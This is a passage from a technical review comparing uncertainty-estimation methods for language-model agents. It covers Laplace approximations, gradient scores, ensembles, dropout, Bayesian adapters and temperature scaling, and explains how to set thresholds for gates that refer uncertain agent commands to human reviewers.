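| Width 128 to 2,048 | σTransfer | 0.65 bits | 0.0014 |
| 1 billion to 7 billion weights | Conventional | 0.70 bits | 0.0036 |
| 1 billion to 7 billion weights | σTransfer | 0.15 bits | below 0.0001 |

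On the public pair, σTransfer selected the same λ for both models in seven of the ten tasks. The time saved varied widely. For one news-classification task, the search took 4 seconds on the small model and 9 seconds on the large one. For a task with many more classes, it took 40 seconds on the small model and 3.7 hours on the large one.

The evidence from the public pair is weaker than it looks in the table. The usual marginal likelihood formula holds the trained weights fixed, although a different λ would move the loss minimum. When the researchers corrected for this on eight of the tasks, σTransfer and the conventional method both had an average gap of 0.56 bits. The 7-billion-weight model also has twice as many layers as the smaller one, and the theory only covers changes in width.

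The loss increases only slightly, even for the conventional method, because it is measured on familiar inputs, whose probabilities barely depend on λ. The choice of λ can matter more for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with digit classifiers, the researchers chose λ at width 128 by how well the model's uncertainty separated digits from clothes, then reused it at width 4,096 to separate digits from letters and Japanese characters. The conventional method's AUROC was 0.74 with the small model's λ and 0.81 with a λ chosen on the large model. μP with an ordinary prior scored 0.42 and 0.75, so reusing the small model's λ made its detection worse than guessing. σTransfer scored 0.95 with either λ. It therefore beat the conventional method even when both used a λ chosen on the large model, which suggests that the rescaled prior and μP training help even when λ isn't transferred.

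Bergna and colleagues also use a small model's uncertainty to decide when a larger model should abstain. Both uses require a family of similar models trained at different widths, which a company that downloads a single model may not have.

### Curvature from substitute text

Choosing λ well doesn't help if the curvature H is wrong. Someone who downloads a model and wants to estimate the uncertainty of the whole model usually has to compute H from text other than the training data.

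Suppose the outsider's substitute text consists of 400 commands to the service that was rare in the real training data. The estimated curvatures would be 0 for the familiar service and 42 for the rare one. With λ = 1, the logit variances would be 1.0 and 0.023, which reverses their true order. A gate that stops commands when logit variance exceeds 0.5 would stop commands to the service that appeared hundreds of times in the real training data and pass commands to the one that appeared once.

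Grünefeld and colleagues tested how far this happens in practice. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort online posts into 20 newsgroups. They estimated the curvature of its last layer from sets of 200 posts, each drawn from one of four broad topics, and pooled all the samples for a reference estimate. They also tried the identity matrix, which doesn't depend on the data and treats every direction in weight space alike.

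The table shows each topic's average uncertainty relative to the reference, scaled so that each row averages 1. A covariance that differed from the reference only in overall size would have 1.00 for every topic.

| Source of the covariance | Science | Computers | Recreation | Politics and religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science posts | 0.66 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 1.46 |
| Computer posts | 0.65 | 0.28 | 1.18 | 1.88 |
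| Recreation posts | 0.84 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 1.15 |
| Politics and religion posts | 1.01 | 1.88 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| All four topics | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| Identity matrix | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.17 |

Each single-topic substitute gave its lowest relative uncertainty on its own topic. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.984 for a representative sample of all four topics, 0.979 for the identity matrix, and between 0.920 and 0.962 for the single-topic substitutes. Mixing two or three topics didn't reliably help, and one mixture of three was about as uneven as the worst single topics. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that "ignorance may be preferable to bias", because someone without the training data can't tell in advance which mixture is representative.

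The experiment probably overstates how well the identity matrix works. With λ = 1 and so few posts behind each estimate, the prior must dominate many directions of the reference too, which pulls the reference towards the identity. Curvature computed from the full training set would be larger relative to λ, and the identity might match it less well. The finding that a substitute suppresses uncertainty on its own topic is more secure, because it follows directly from how curvature works.

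Yang and Zhang (2025) made the same compromise in *Many Minds from One Model*, where they sampled varied versions of a single language model. They also judged that the true shape of the posterior can't be estimated without training data or gradients, so they used equally wide noise in every direction and set its width by hand. Because they were aiming for more diverse answers, their results don't show whether such noise can detect errors.

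### A score from the gradient alone

The identity matrix leads to a very simple uncertainty score. Let p(θ) be the probability that the model gives to its answer when its weights are θ. Near the trained weights,

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

where g is the gradient of the probability with respect to the weights. If the weights have covariance Σ, the variance of the probability is gᵀΣg. Replacing Σ with σ²I, which has the same variance σ² in every direction, gives

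variance of p ≈ σ²‖g‖²

Because σ² is the same for every input, it doesn't affect how a single model's answers rank. Grünefeld and colleagues drop it and use ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient, as their epistemic score. Computing this score takes one backward pass and no training data. Their aleatoric score is p(1 − p), which comes directly from the model's output.

Making λ very large gives the same result, because the curvature becomes negligible beside λ and (H + λI)⁻¹ approaches I/λ. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that large language models are already close to this limit, because their loss is nearly flat in most directions.

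In the two-command example, both services get a gradient score of 0.011, but the score depends strongly on the model's confidence. For a yes-or-no answer, g equals p(1 − p) times the Jacobian of the logit, so raising the logit from 2 to 6 would cut the score by a factor of about 1,800 even if the Jacobian stayed the same. In classification, the "epistemic" score therefore contains much of the information in the aleatoric one.

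For an answer of several tokens, Grünefeld and colleagues take the gradient of the average token probability. This still needs only one backward pass, far fewer than Laplace-LoRA. But averaging can hide a single doubtful token. If only one token in a 50-token shell command is sensitive to the weights, averaging divides its gradient by 50 and the score by 2,500. That token could be the name of the volume to delete. Gradients from different tokens can also cancel when a change in the weights makes one token more likely and another less likely. An engineer could avoid both problems by scoring a separate yes-or-no judgement of whether the command is safe.

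### What the gradient score misses

Grünefeld and colleagues first compared the score with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that is practical only for small networks. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the Monte Carlo variance.

| Problem | Gradient score | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes with a straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
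| Two classes in opposite corners (XOR) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes in concentric rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression on a straight line | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression on a curve | 0.81 | 0.97 |

In classification, curvature added almost nothing. The sigmoid helps explain this, since its factor p(1 − p) affects both scores equally and can outweigh differences in curvature. Regression has no such factor. On the curve, the steepest direction had about 15,000 times the curvature of the flattest, and ignoring this difference made the score clearly worse. On the straight line, the ratio was only 3.2 and the two scores were almost the same.

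The match also varied with network size. On the rings problem, the gradient score's correlation was 0.97 for a model with 12 weights, fell as low as 0.66 for medium-sized networks, and recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights. Grünefeld and colleagues expect the match to improve further in language models, but the largest network they could check had 67 million weights, and the reference for that network was a rough approximation that treats all weights as independent.

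These classification problems may also be easier for the gradient score than an agent's work. They involve simple two-dimensional patterns, and little in them resembles a service that the model has seen only once. The finding that curvature adds little may not hold where training data are very unevenly spread, which is the situation a gate is meant to handle.

The researchers then tested whether the scores could predict wrong answers from four language models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4. They used questions from TriviaQA, which covers facts such as the title of Michael Jackson's autobiography, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds. They compared the scores with three other methods. For P(True), they asked the model whether its own answer was correct. For naive entropy, they sampled ten answers and measured how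 much the answers varied. For semantic entropy, they did the same after grouping answers that meant the same thing.

| Score | AUROC on TriviaQA | AUROC on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Naive entropy | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Aleatoric score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gradient score | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric and gradient scores combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

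The gradient score took between 0.06 and 0.15 seconds per answer, 46 to 107 times less than the alternatives. Used alone, however, it was barely better than guessing on factual questions, where models can be as confident in facts they have learned wrongly as in those they have learned correctly. On TruthfulQA, adding it to the aleatoric score raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.63, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.018). Combining the scores also required labelled answers to train a small classifier to weigh them.

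Grünefeld and colleagues say their results vary too much between models for anyone to rely on the scores for individual predictions. Phi-4's gradient score had an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA and 0.42 on TriviaQA.

Leaving out the curvature doesn't remove the need to choose a prior for gating. The constant σ² has no effect on the ranking of one model's answers, but the cost rule requires a probability of error, which can't be calculated from ‖g‖² without setting σ². In the two-command example, σ² = 1 would lower both probabilities from 0.88 to 0.84, and the agent would run both commands. With σ² = 5, both would fall to 0.76, and the agent would refer both to a human.

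A developer also can't reuse the scale from another model. When Grünefeld and colleagues fitted the relation between score and correctness on three models and applied it to the fourth, the average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing by the size of each model's weights didn't help. A company that upgrades its agent's model would have to collect labelled outcomes and fit the relation again.

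Whether curvature is worth using thus depends on what the agent predicts and what data the company holds. If the agent estimates a quantity, such as how long a migration will take, the regression results favour a Laplace approximation, provided the company has suitable training data. If the agent judges whether a command is safe, the gradient score is a sensible baseline, and curvature is worth using only if it beats that baseline on the company's own records, especially on kinds of commands that were rare in training. Someone who has only the weights is probably better off with the gradient score than with curvature computed from text on a single subject, but the question-answering results suggest that the gradient score would be a weak basis for letting an agent delete anything.

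## Curvature compared with ensembles, dropout and repeated sampling

Several alternatives to curvature-based methods test whether an answer changes when the model's weights or its random choice of words change. Deep ensembles, dropout, variational adapters and training-free noise change the weights, while repeated sampling changes only the choice of words. Self-assessment instead prompts the model to evaluate its own answer, and temperature scaling adjusts the model's output probabilities.

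*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use only a model's output as often effective but unable to probe uncertainty in its weights. A method must vary the weights to measure epistemic uncertainty in the sense of a BALD score. The varied weights must also be consistent with the training data, which some popular methods don't ensure.

### Methods that vary the weights

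To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains several networks or adapters with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The average of their predictions gives a probability, and their disagreement gives a BALD score. An ensemble of ten needs ten times the training and storage, and ten forward passes per query.

In the earlier model with two equal inputs, the ensemble's members disagree because they start with different weights. Training fixes the sum of the weights at 2 but never changes their difference, because every gradient moves both weights by the same amount. If the starting weights have a variance of 1 and there is no penalty on large weights, the members' predictions for the unfamiliar input (3, 0) have a variance of 4.5. This equals the Laplace estimate with λ = 1, so the random starting weights act as the prior. For the familiar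 input (3, 3), the ensemble's variance is zero and the Laplace variance is 0.09, because changing the seed doesn't capture the uncertainty from having only 100 examples. With a penalty on large weights, long enough training would bring every member to weights of 1 and 1, removing all disagreement.

Ensembles of adapters may have less variety, because the adapters all start out behaving exactly like the released model. In their earlier paper on adapters, Samplawski and colleagues cite findings that ensembles and dropout only marginally improved adapters' uncertainty estimates.

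Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Ordinary dropout switches off a random share of a layer's inputs at each training step. The Monte Carlo version also does this when the model answers, and averages several passes. The noise depends on the size of the weights, which can be a poor guide to how much the model has learned. In the two-command example, if the weight is 1 for the familiar service and 0.12 for the unfamiliar one, a dropout rate of 10% gives logit variances of 0.11 and 0.0016 respectively. Dropout therefore wrongly treats the familiar service as more uncertain. A weight trained on few examples tends to stay small, so switching off its input changes little. The effect may be less extreme in a large network, which spreads what it has learned over many weights.

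During training, variational adapters learn how far each weight can vary. BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by Backprop) learns a Gaussian mean and width for every entry of the adapter's A matrix. Each training step draws weights from these Gaussians, and the loss penalizes departures from the prior. A width therefore stays large unless varying that weight harms the fit. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the best variance would be 1/(h + λ), the same as in the diagonal Laplace approximation. BLoB would then share that approximation's main weakness of ignoring correlations between weights.

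BLoB adds about 1.6 million trainable numbers to a rank-8 adapter on a model with 7 billion weights. ScalaBL, from Samplawski and colleagues' earlier paper, adds 912, because it learns widths only for a short list of numbers placed between A and B. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses small random matrices to generate both A and B, and allows distributions more flexible than a Gaussian. The paper reports that training takes about 1.2 times as much compute as ordinary LoRA and that calibration error falls by up to 84%.

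*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TFB, a method that adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter, with the same width in every direction it varies. A binary search, which needs no gradients, finds the largest width that raises the loss on a set of familiar examples by no more than a chosen tolerance, typically 0.3%. Under certain conditions, this search is equivalent to variational inference restricted to Gaussians of this shape.

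Suppose 88% of commands to the familiar service are safe, as the model predicts. The model's loss on these commands rises by 0.3% when the logit variance reaches about 0.021. TFB would then use the same variance for the unfamiliar service, although Laplace gives 0.91 there.

| Method | Logit variance, familiar service | Logit variance, unfamiliar service |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0.024 | 0.91 |
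| Variational adapter, if the loss is quadratic | 0.024 | 0.91 |
| Dropout at 10% | 0.11 | 0.0016 |
| TFB | 0.021 | 0.021 |

In a real network, the same change in the weights affects the output more for some inputs than for others, so equal noise can still be informative, as the gradient score is. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on school science questions and tested it on college chemistry, TFB cut its calibration error from 32.5% to 14.6%.

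### Methods that vary only the output

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, regardless of wording. Suppose we sample a model's next command ten times. If six of the commands would delete the test volume, three would empty it and one would detach it, the semantic entropy is 1.3 bits. If all ten would delete the volume, it is zero.

The entropy formula counts all of this variation as aleatoric, but in practice the variation can still reveal ignorance, since a model that lacks a fact may spread its guesses over several answers. It can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Shi and colleagues mention a related method that uses sampled answers to estimate a lower bound on the model's uncertainty. They argue that neither method captures true model uncertainty, because neither represents a distribution over the weights.

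Self-assessment takes one short extra query, prompting the model to rate its confidence or label its answer correct or incorrect. The result depends on how the model has learned to describe its own reliability. In tests by Grünefeld and colleagues, self-assessment still ranked errors on TriviaQA better than semantic entropy did. Both methods work through a closed model's ordinary interface, so PocketOS could have used either.

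Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number T, chosen on held-out examples. With T = 1.5, the probability for both commands in the example falls from 0.88 to 0.79, so an agent with a threshold of 0.80 refers both to a human. For yes-or-no judgements, no value of T changes the order of the confidence scores, so their AUROC stays the same. Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence, but it can't distinguish a service with many training examples from one with a single example.

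The amount of computation these methods need depends on what the agent is doing. For a short question, sampling ten answers and using ten sets of weights both take about ten times the work. But an agent often has to process a long history first. Suppose the history is 20,000 tokens long and a command takes 50. A fixed model can process the history once and reuse the stored result for ten commands, for a total of 20,500 tokens. The stored result depends on the adapter weights, so ten sets of weights would require processing the history ten times, for a total of 200,500 tokens. The agent could instead keep ten copies running throughout the task, but this would take ten times the storage for intermediate results.

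Weight sampling has an advantage over Laplace-LoRA for long outputs. Ten forward passes give ten probabilities for every token of a command the agent has already written, without backward passes.

### Bayesian Adaptation Gym

Samplawski and colleagues built their benchmark because the usual tests left little room for fine-tuning to improve accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. They added tasks with more to learn, such as working out the output of a logic circuit, on which fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%.

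The experiments used Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and versions that also take images as input with 2 to 8 billion. All the methods used rank-8 adapters, and the sampling methods drew ten samples per answer. The results are averages over four seeds. The table shows calibration error on ARC-Challenge, in percent.

| Method | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
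| Trained weights only | 36.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 8.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 34.8 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 24.5 | 14.7 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Laplace | 5.7 | 18.3 | 31.9 | 42.9 | 45.7 |
| BLoB | 4.5 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| ScalaBL | 12.2 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| TFB | 22.4 | 14.5 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

Temperature scaling had the lowest calibration error at every size from 1.7 billion weights up, and dropout had almost no effect. Laplace's calibration got worse as the models improved. With Laplace, the 14-billion-weight model answered 90.1% of questions correctly, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy was 45.7 points. Overconfidence could produce a gap of at most about 10 points at that accuracy, so the model was underconfident, with an average confidence of only about 44%. A gate with a threshold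 of 0.80 would refer most of these questions to a person, even though the model usually answers them correctly.

A prior that is too loose would produce this pattern. The researchers copied each method's settings from its original implementation, and the settings for Laplace may not have suited these models. Laplace's results also varied by task. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, its calibration error was 7.1% for the model with 8 billion weights.

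Winogrande, which asks what a missing word in a sentence refers to, comes with training sets of several sizes. The table shows the negative log-likelihood for the model with 8 billion weights. A model that gave each answer a probability of 50% would score 0.69.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
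| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.99 | 2.37 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Deep ensemble | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Laplace | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| TFB | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |

Laplace was the best of the weight-varying methods on the smallest training set and the best of all the methods on the largest. Temperature scaling had an advantage because the researchers fitted T on 30,164 held-out examples, 188 times as many as the smallest training set contained. T is a single number and can be fitted on far fewer examples, but a company with only 160 labelled commands would have to take some of them out of training.

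With 10,234 training examples, the methods nearly converged. For an agent, the total may matter less than how the examples are distributed. A company could have 10,000 labelled commands but only one that involves a particular service, and for that service it would still be in the small-data regime.

The benchmark also tested unfamiliar inputs by adding increasing noise to medical scans and asking a model yes-or-no questions about them. Accuracy fell with every method. At the highest noise level, the model with only its trained weights stayed confident in its wrong answers, while Laplace, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. The comparison covered only wrong answers, so a method could do well by being less certain about everything, whereas a gate needs a method that is less certain about wrong answers than about right ones.

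A change of subject was harder to handle. The smallest model, fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, correctly answered only about 30% of four-option college physics questions. Its calibration error rose from 5.6% to 19.3% with temperature scaling, from 5.2% to 16.1% with BLoB, and from 12.2% to 28.7% with Laplace. A correction fitted on familiar questions is unreliable on unfamiliar ones, and averaging over weights only partly solved the problem.

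In the active-learning test, a model learned to match plotted curves to formulas, starting with 10 labelled examples and adding 10 more in each round. Methods that sample weights selected examples by BALD score, and the others used the entropy of a single prediction. Every Bayesian method except Laplace had a better negative log-likelihood than the simple baselines, and ScalaBL did especially well. The researchers suspect that so few examples gave Laplace a poor estimate of the curvature. A better negative log-likelihood can come from selecting useful examples or from averaging over weights, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

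Laplace also used by far the most memory when answering, and the gap grew with model size. The sampling methods used about as much memory as a single model because they ran their ten passes one after another, which made them much slower. Laplace was also slower than a single pass. In their earlier paper, Samplawski and colleagues couldn't run Laplace on a model with 32 billion weights, even when they compressed the weights and processed one question at a time on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

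The benchmark paper recommends collecting a validation set and using temperature scaling when the main goal is a well-calibrated classifier. It finds Bayesian adapters most useful when the base model knows little about the task and there are few training examples. It calls BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL the most promising methods and Laplace inconsistent. The same researchers developed ScalaBL, although the published tables also show many cases where it loses.

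The benchmark reports accuracy, calibration error, negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, but not how well each method ranks errors, which is the most relevant measurement for choosing a gate. It doesn't test abstention or deferral, and its answers are multiple-choice or yes-or-no. It also covers only adapters, so it can't show whether a posterior over a whole model would do better.

Results in the earlier paper differ somewhat. On a model with 32 billion weights, an ensemble of three adapters had the best negative log-likelihood on four of six tasks. On a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, Laplace had the lowest calibration error on college chemistry and physics, at 14.3% and 11.9%, compared with 19.5% and 17.3% for the ensemble. But Laplace was less accurate on both subjects, and each test had only about 100 questions. The ranking of the methods varies too much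 between models and tasks for a company to choose one from published averages.

### Why ensembles and curvature should agree

Ensembles and Laplace approximations look very different, but in theory they can estimate the same quantity. The earlier shortcut for the BALD score is the two-answer case of a formula from Jain and Bates, in which the mutual information with n training examples approaches

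(1/2n) × Σ σₖ²/pₖ

The sum runs over the possible answers, and pₖ is the true probability of answer k. The variance σₖ² comes from multiplying the inverse Fisher information on both sides by the gradient of pₖ. A Laplace approximation does this calculation once the data outweigh the prior.

The same limit applies to the bootstrap, which involves retraining the model many times on randomly reweighted versions of the data. Jain and Bates show that the ratio of the bootstrap's estimate to the true mutual information approaches 1 as the amount of data grows, provided that the model can represent the truth and only one setting of its weights is correct.

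Unlike a bootstrap, a deep ensemble keeps the data fixed and changes only the seeds. To connect the two, Jain and Bates trained an ensemble on each reweighted dataset and split the bootstrap's uncertainty into a part due to seeds and a part due to data. The table shows the data part and an ordinary ensemble's estimate, each relative to the seed part.

| Task | Part due to data | Ordinary ensemble |
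|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| News articles | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.84 |

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ensemble captured nearly 90% of the bootstrap's total (0.98 out of 1.11), but on skin lesions it captured about half (0.84 out of 1.66). The skin-lesion model was a small network trained on 900 images, using features from a frozen pretrained model. That setup is closer than CIFAR-10 to a company fine-tuning an adapter on a few hundred commands, so an ensemble might miss much of the uncertainty there too.

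The link between the bootstrap and ensembles is an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't cover. If a network had a single best setting of its weights and training always found it, changing the seed would make no difference. The large contribution from seeds is therefore a sign that these networks break the theorem's assumptions. Jain and Bates call the assumptions about the weights tenuous for deep networks.

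Ensembles and Laplace can give different uncertainty estimates because only an ensemble can include the separate solutions that different seeds reach. In an experiment with a small digit classifier, Jain and Bates used influence functions, which rely on the same inverse curvature as Laplace, to approximate 100 retrained models from a single trained one. The resulting uncertainty was about a tenth of what Monte Carlo dropout gave. They suspect that starting from one trained model missed the variation between seeds. However, dropout is a doubtful reference, and the approximation changed only the last two layers.

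### Whether the two uncertainties can be separated

A gate that uses epistemic uncertainty needs a score that doesn't simply rise and fall with aleatoric uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Mucsányi and colleagues found that the two estimates often rank inputs in much the same order. It also cites a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates must be correlated to some extent. So a good epistemic score may be correlated with the aleatoric one, but it shouldn't respond to changes in noise alone.

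The earlier formula for a yes-or-no answer, p(1 − p)v/2, shows when this is possible. Suppose a service has n training examples, enough to outweigh the prior. The logit variance v is then 1/(n p(1 − p)), so the factors of p(1 − p) cancel and the mutual information is 1/(2n), however noisy the labels are. If the prior dominates, v stays near 1/λ and the factors don't cancel, so the epistemic score rises as p approaches 50%, just as the aleatoric score does. The two scores are therefore hardest to separate for unfamiliar inputs, where the distinction is most useful to a gate.

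Toure and Stephens tested how well epistemic and aleatoric scores separate by replacing a share of the training labels with random ones. They divided the percentage change in the epistemic score by the percentage change in the aleatoric score, ignoring the sign. A ratio of 0 means perfect separation, and 1 means both scores change by the same percentage. The ratio for mutual information never exceeded 0.04 when they trained a whole image network with a variational posterior, but it ranged from 0.74 to 1.83 when they trained only a Bayesian final part on top of a frozen, pretrained network.

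They suggest that the way earlier researchers trained their models may explain the poor separation that Mucsányi and colleagues found. The result is also a reason for caution about last-layer Laplace, which likewise puts a posterior on fixed features. The experiment didn't include Laplace or language models, though. A LoRA adapter may also do better because it can change the earlier layers. A company could run the same check by randomising some of its labels, retraining the adapter and seeing which score changes.

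### Evidence from deferral

Toure and Stephens also tested deferral itself, on retinal photographs from patients with diabetes. Patients can lose their sight if serious disease is missed, while a false alarm leads only to another examination. The researchers pooled 39,970 photographs and trained a network with a variational posterior to sort them into four grades, two of them serious. A policy deferred the photographs with the highest scores, and the researchers counted how many of the remaining serious cases the network classified as safe.

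Mutual information measures how much plausible weights disagree, but it doesn't show which grade they disagree about. The researchers split it into one part per grade, equal to the variance of that grade's probability divided by twice its average. Dividing by the average gives more weight to disagreement about unlikely grades. For example, with a variance of 0.0025, a grade's part is 0.0025 when its average probability is 0.5 and 0.021 when it is 0.06.

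| Score used for deferral | Serious cases called safe, with 80% of photographs kept | Area under the risk curve |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the most likely grade | 43.9% | 0.639 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 40.1% | 0.604 |
| Mutual information | 33.9% | 0.436 |
| Largest part from a serious grade | 30.2% | 0.285 |

Both epistemic scores beat the two measures of total uncertainty. This is direct evidence that separating the uncertainties can help with deferral, at least when one kind of error matters much more than the others. The researchers didn't include the simplest rule for this situation, which is to defer when the average prediction gives a serious grade too high a probability. Comparing the scores with that rule would show whether epistemic uncertainty was needed or whether paying attention to the serious grades was enough. The test also involved no doctors, so every deferred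 case was counted as solved.

The best score depended on the method that supplied the posterior. With dropout, the score for serious grades had an area of 0.419 (lower is better), barely better than mutual information at 0.425. A different score, which measures how much probability moves between safe and serious grades from one sample to the next, had an area of 0.197. That score's area was 0.223 with an ensemble of five networks, but 0.416 with the variational posterior. An engineer therefore has to test the score and the posterior together.

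Samplawski and colleagues compared Laplace with ensembles but didn't test deferral, and Toure and Stephens tested deferral without Laplace, so neither study shows whether curvature or an ensemble would choose better cases for a person to review. Until someone tests this on agents, a company with access to the weights could start with temperature scaling on its own held-out commands. A method that varies the weights is worth the extra computation if it then ranks the remaining errors better. The table compares the options, including the computation each needs per query with ten samples.

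| Method | Access needed | Cost per query | What it measures | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Weights, gradients, training data | One forward pass, plus a gradient for each candidate answer | Epistemic uncertainty around one solution | Lowest loss on Winogrande with 10,234 examples |
| Deep ensemble | Weights and data for ten training runs | Ten passes | Epistemic uncertainty across several solutions | Lowest loss on four of six tasks with 32 billion weights |
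| Monte Carlo dropout | Weights of a model trained with dropout | Ten passes | Sensitivity to missing inputs, a rough stand-in for epistemic uncertainty | Lowest risk on retinal photographs, with a specialised score |
| BLoB and ScalaBL | Weights and training data | Ten passes | Epistemic uncertainty about the adapter | Calibration errors of 3.0% and 3.6% on ARC-Challenge with 8 billion weights |
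| TFB | Weights and some familiar examples | Ten passes | Sensitivity to equal noise in the adapter | Calibration error on college chemistry cut from 32.5% to 14.6% |
| Semantic entropy | Text output | Ten answers, plus a comparison of their meanings | Variation between answers from fixed weights | AUROC of 0.55 on TriviaQA |
| Self-assessment | Text output, ideally with token probabilities | One short extra query | The model's learned judgement of its answer | AUROC of 0.69 on TriviaQA |
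| Temperature scaling | Logits and labelled held-out examples | One pass | Total uncertainty, rescaled | Lowest calibration error on ARC-Challenge from 1.7 billion weights up |

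## Setting the threshold and testing the gate on single answers

Once a company has an uncertainty score, it needs a threshold and some evidence that the resulting gate works. Both require labelled cases that played no part in training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold out commands with known outcomes and divide them into three sets, one for tuning λ and calibrating the probabilities, one for choosing the threshold, and one for the final test. Commands from the same task resemble each other, so each task should go into a single set, with the most recent tasks in the test set.
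2. Score the held-out commands with the finished model.
3. Choose the threshold by cost, by how many cases people can review, or by a limit on the error rate.
4. Fix the threshold, then test it on the third set and on a kind of unfamiliar case that didn't influence any earlier step.

### Cost, review budget or error limit

If the score is a calibrated probability, the cost rule gives the threshold directly. A BALD score has no such formula, so the engineer tries each threshold on held-out cases and adds up the costs. In the earlier example, five actions had scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the third and fifth were wrong. If a mistake costs 100 and a referral costs 20, referring actions above 0.3 costs 60, referring those above 0.6 costs 120, and referring all five costs 100. The engineer would choose 0.3, though a real choice needs hundreds of cases.

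Some mistakes are often worse than others. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that predicted whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon each day. They assumed that missing a warm day was as bad as using 100 expert reviews, and that a false alarm was as bad as using three. If the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when a prediction of a safe day has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, or when a prediction of a warm day has more than a 33% chance. A model that judges commands needs a similar pair of thresholds, because running a harmful command is usually much worse than blocking a harmless one.

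Their results also show why AUROC is a poor basis for choosing a gate. They trained an error estimator on six kinds of signal, including disagreement within an ensemble. The estimator ranked errors better than the model's plain confidence, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But its loss was equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule applied to plain confidence. AUROC covers the whole ranking, while the loss depended mainly on estimates near the 1% threshold. The researchers had only about 100 errors for learning those estimates, and the estimator sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%.

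It is simpler to set the threshold from a review budget. If engineers can check 20 of the 1,000 commands an agent proposes each day, the threshold is the score that 2% of held-out commands exceed. When the stakes vary, the gate should rank commands by the expected saving from review instead of by score. For example, engineers should review a command with a 2% chance of a mistake that would cost 10,000 before one with a 50% chance of a mistake that would cost 10.

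The company may also want to know how many errors remain after a given amount of review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) examined this for a system that worked out patients' courses of treatment. Its calibrated score had a calibration error of 0.058, against 0.278 for the language model's self-reported confidence. The error rate estimated from self-reported confidence would have fallen below 5% only after reviewers had checked 84% of patients, whereas the true rate fell below 5% at about 63%.

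The third option is to limit the error rate among the answers that the gate allows. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of conformal risk control to do this. For each candidate threshold, the method counts the allowed held-out answers and the errors among them. It uses these counts to calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors with a probability of 5%. The gate uses the loosest threshold whose bound is under the limit.

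With a limit of 10%, 4 errors in 100 allowed answers would pass because the bound is 8.9%, but 5 errors would fail because the bound is 10.2%. Even with no errors, at least 29 allowed answers are needed to support a 10% limit, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Few companies have thousands of labelled deletions, so a very low limit for irreversible commands may be impossible to support.

On a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B had an error rate of 12.6% when it answered every question. The method reduced this to 7.0% while still answering 84.9% of them. Gemma-3-4B had an error rate of 22.3% when it answered every question, and with the method it answered only 29.4% of them. Limiting errors therefore doesn't ensure that an agent answers enough questions to be useful.

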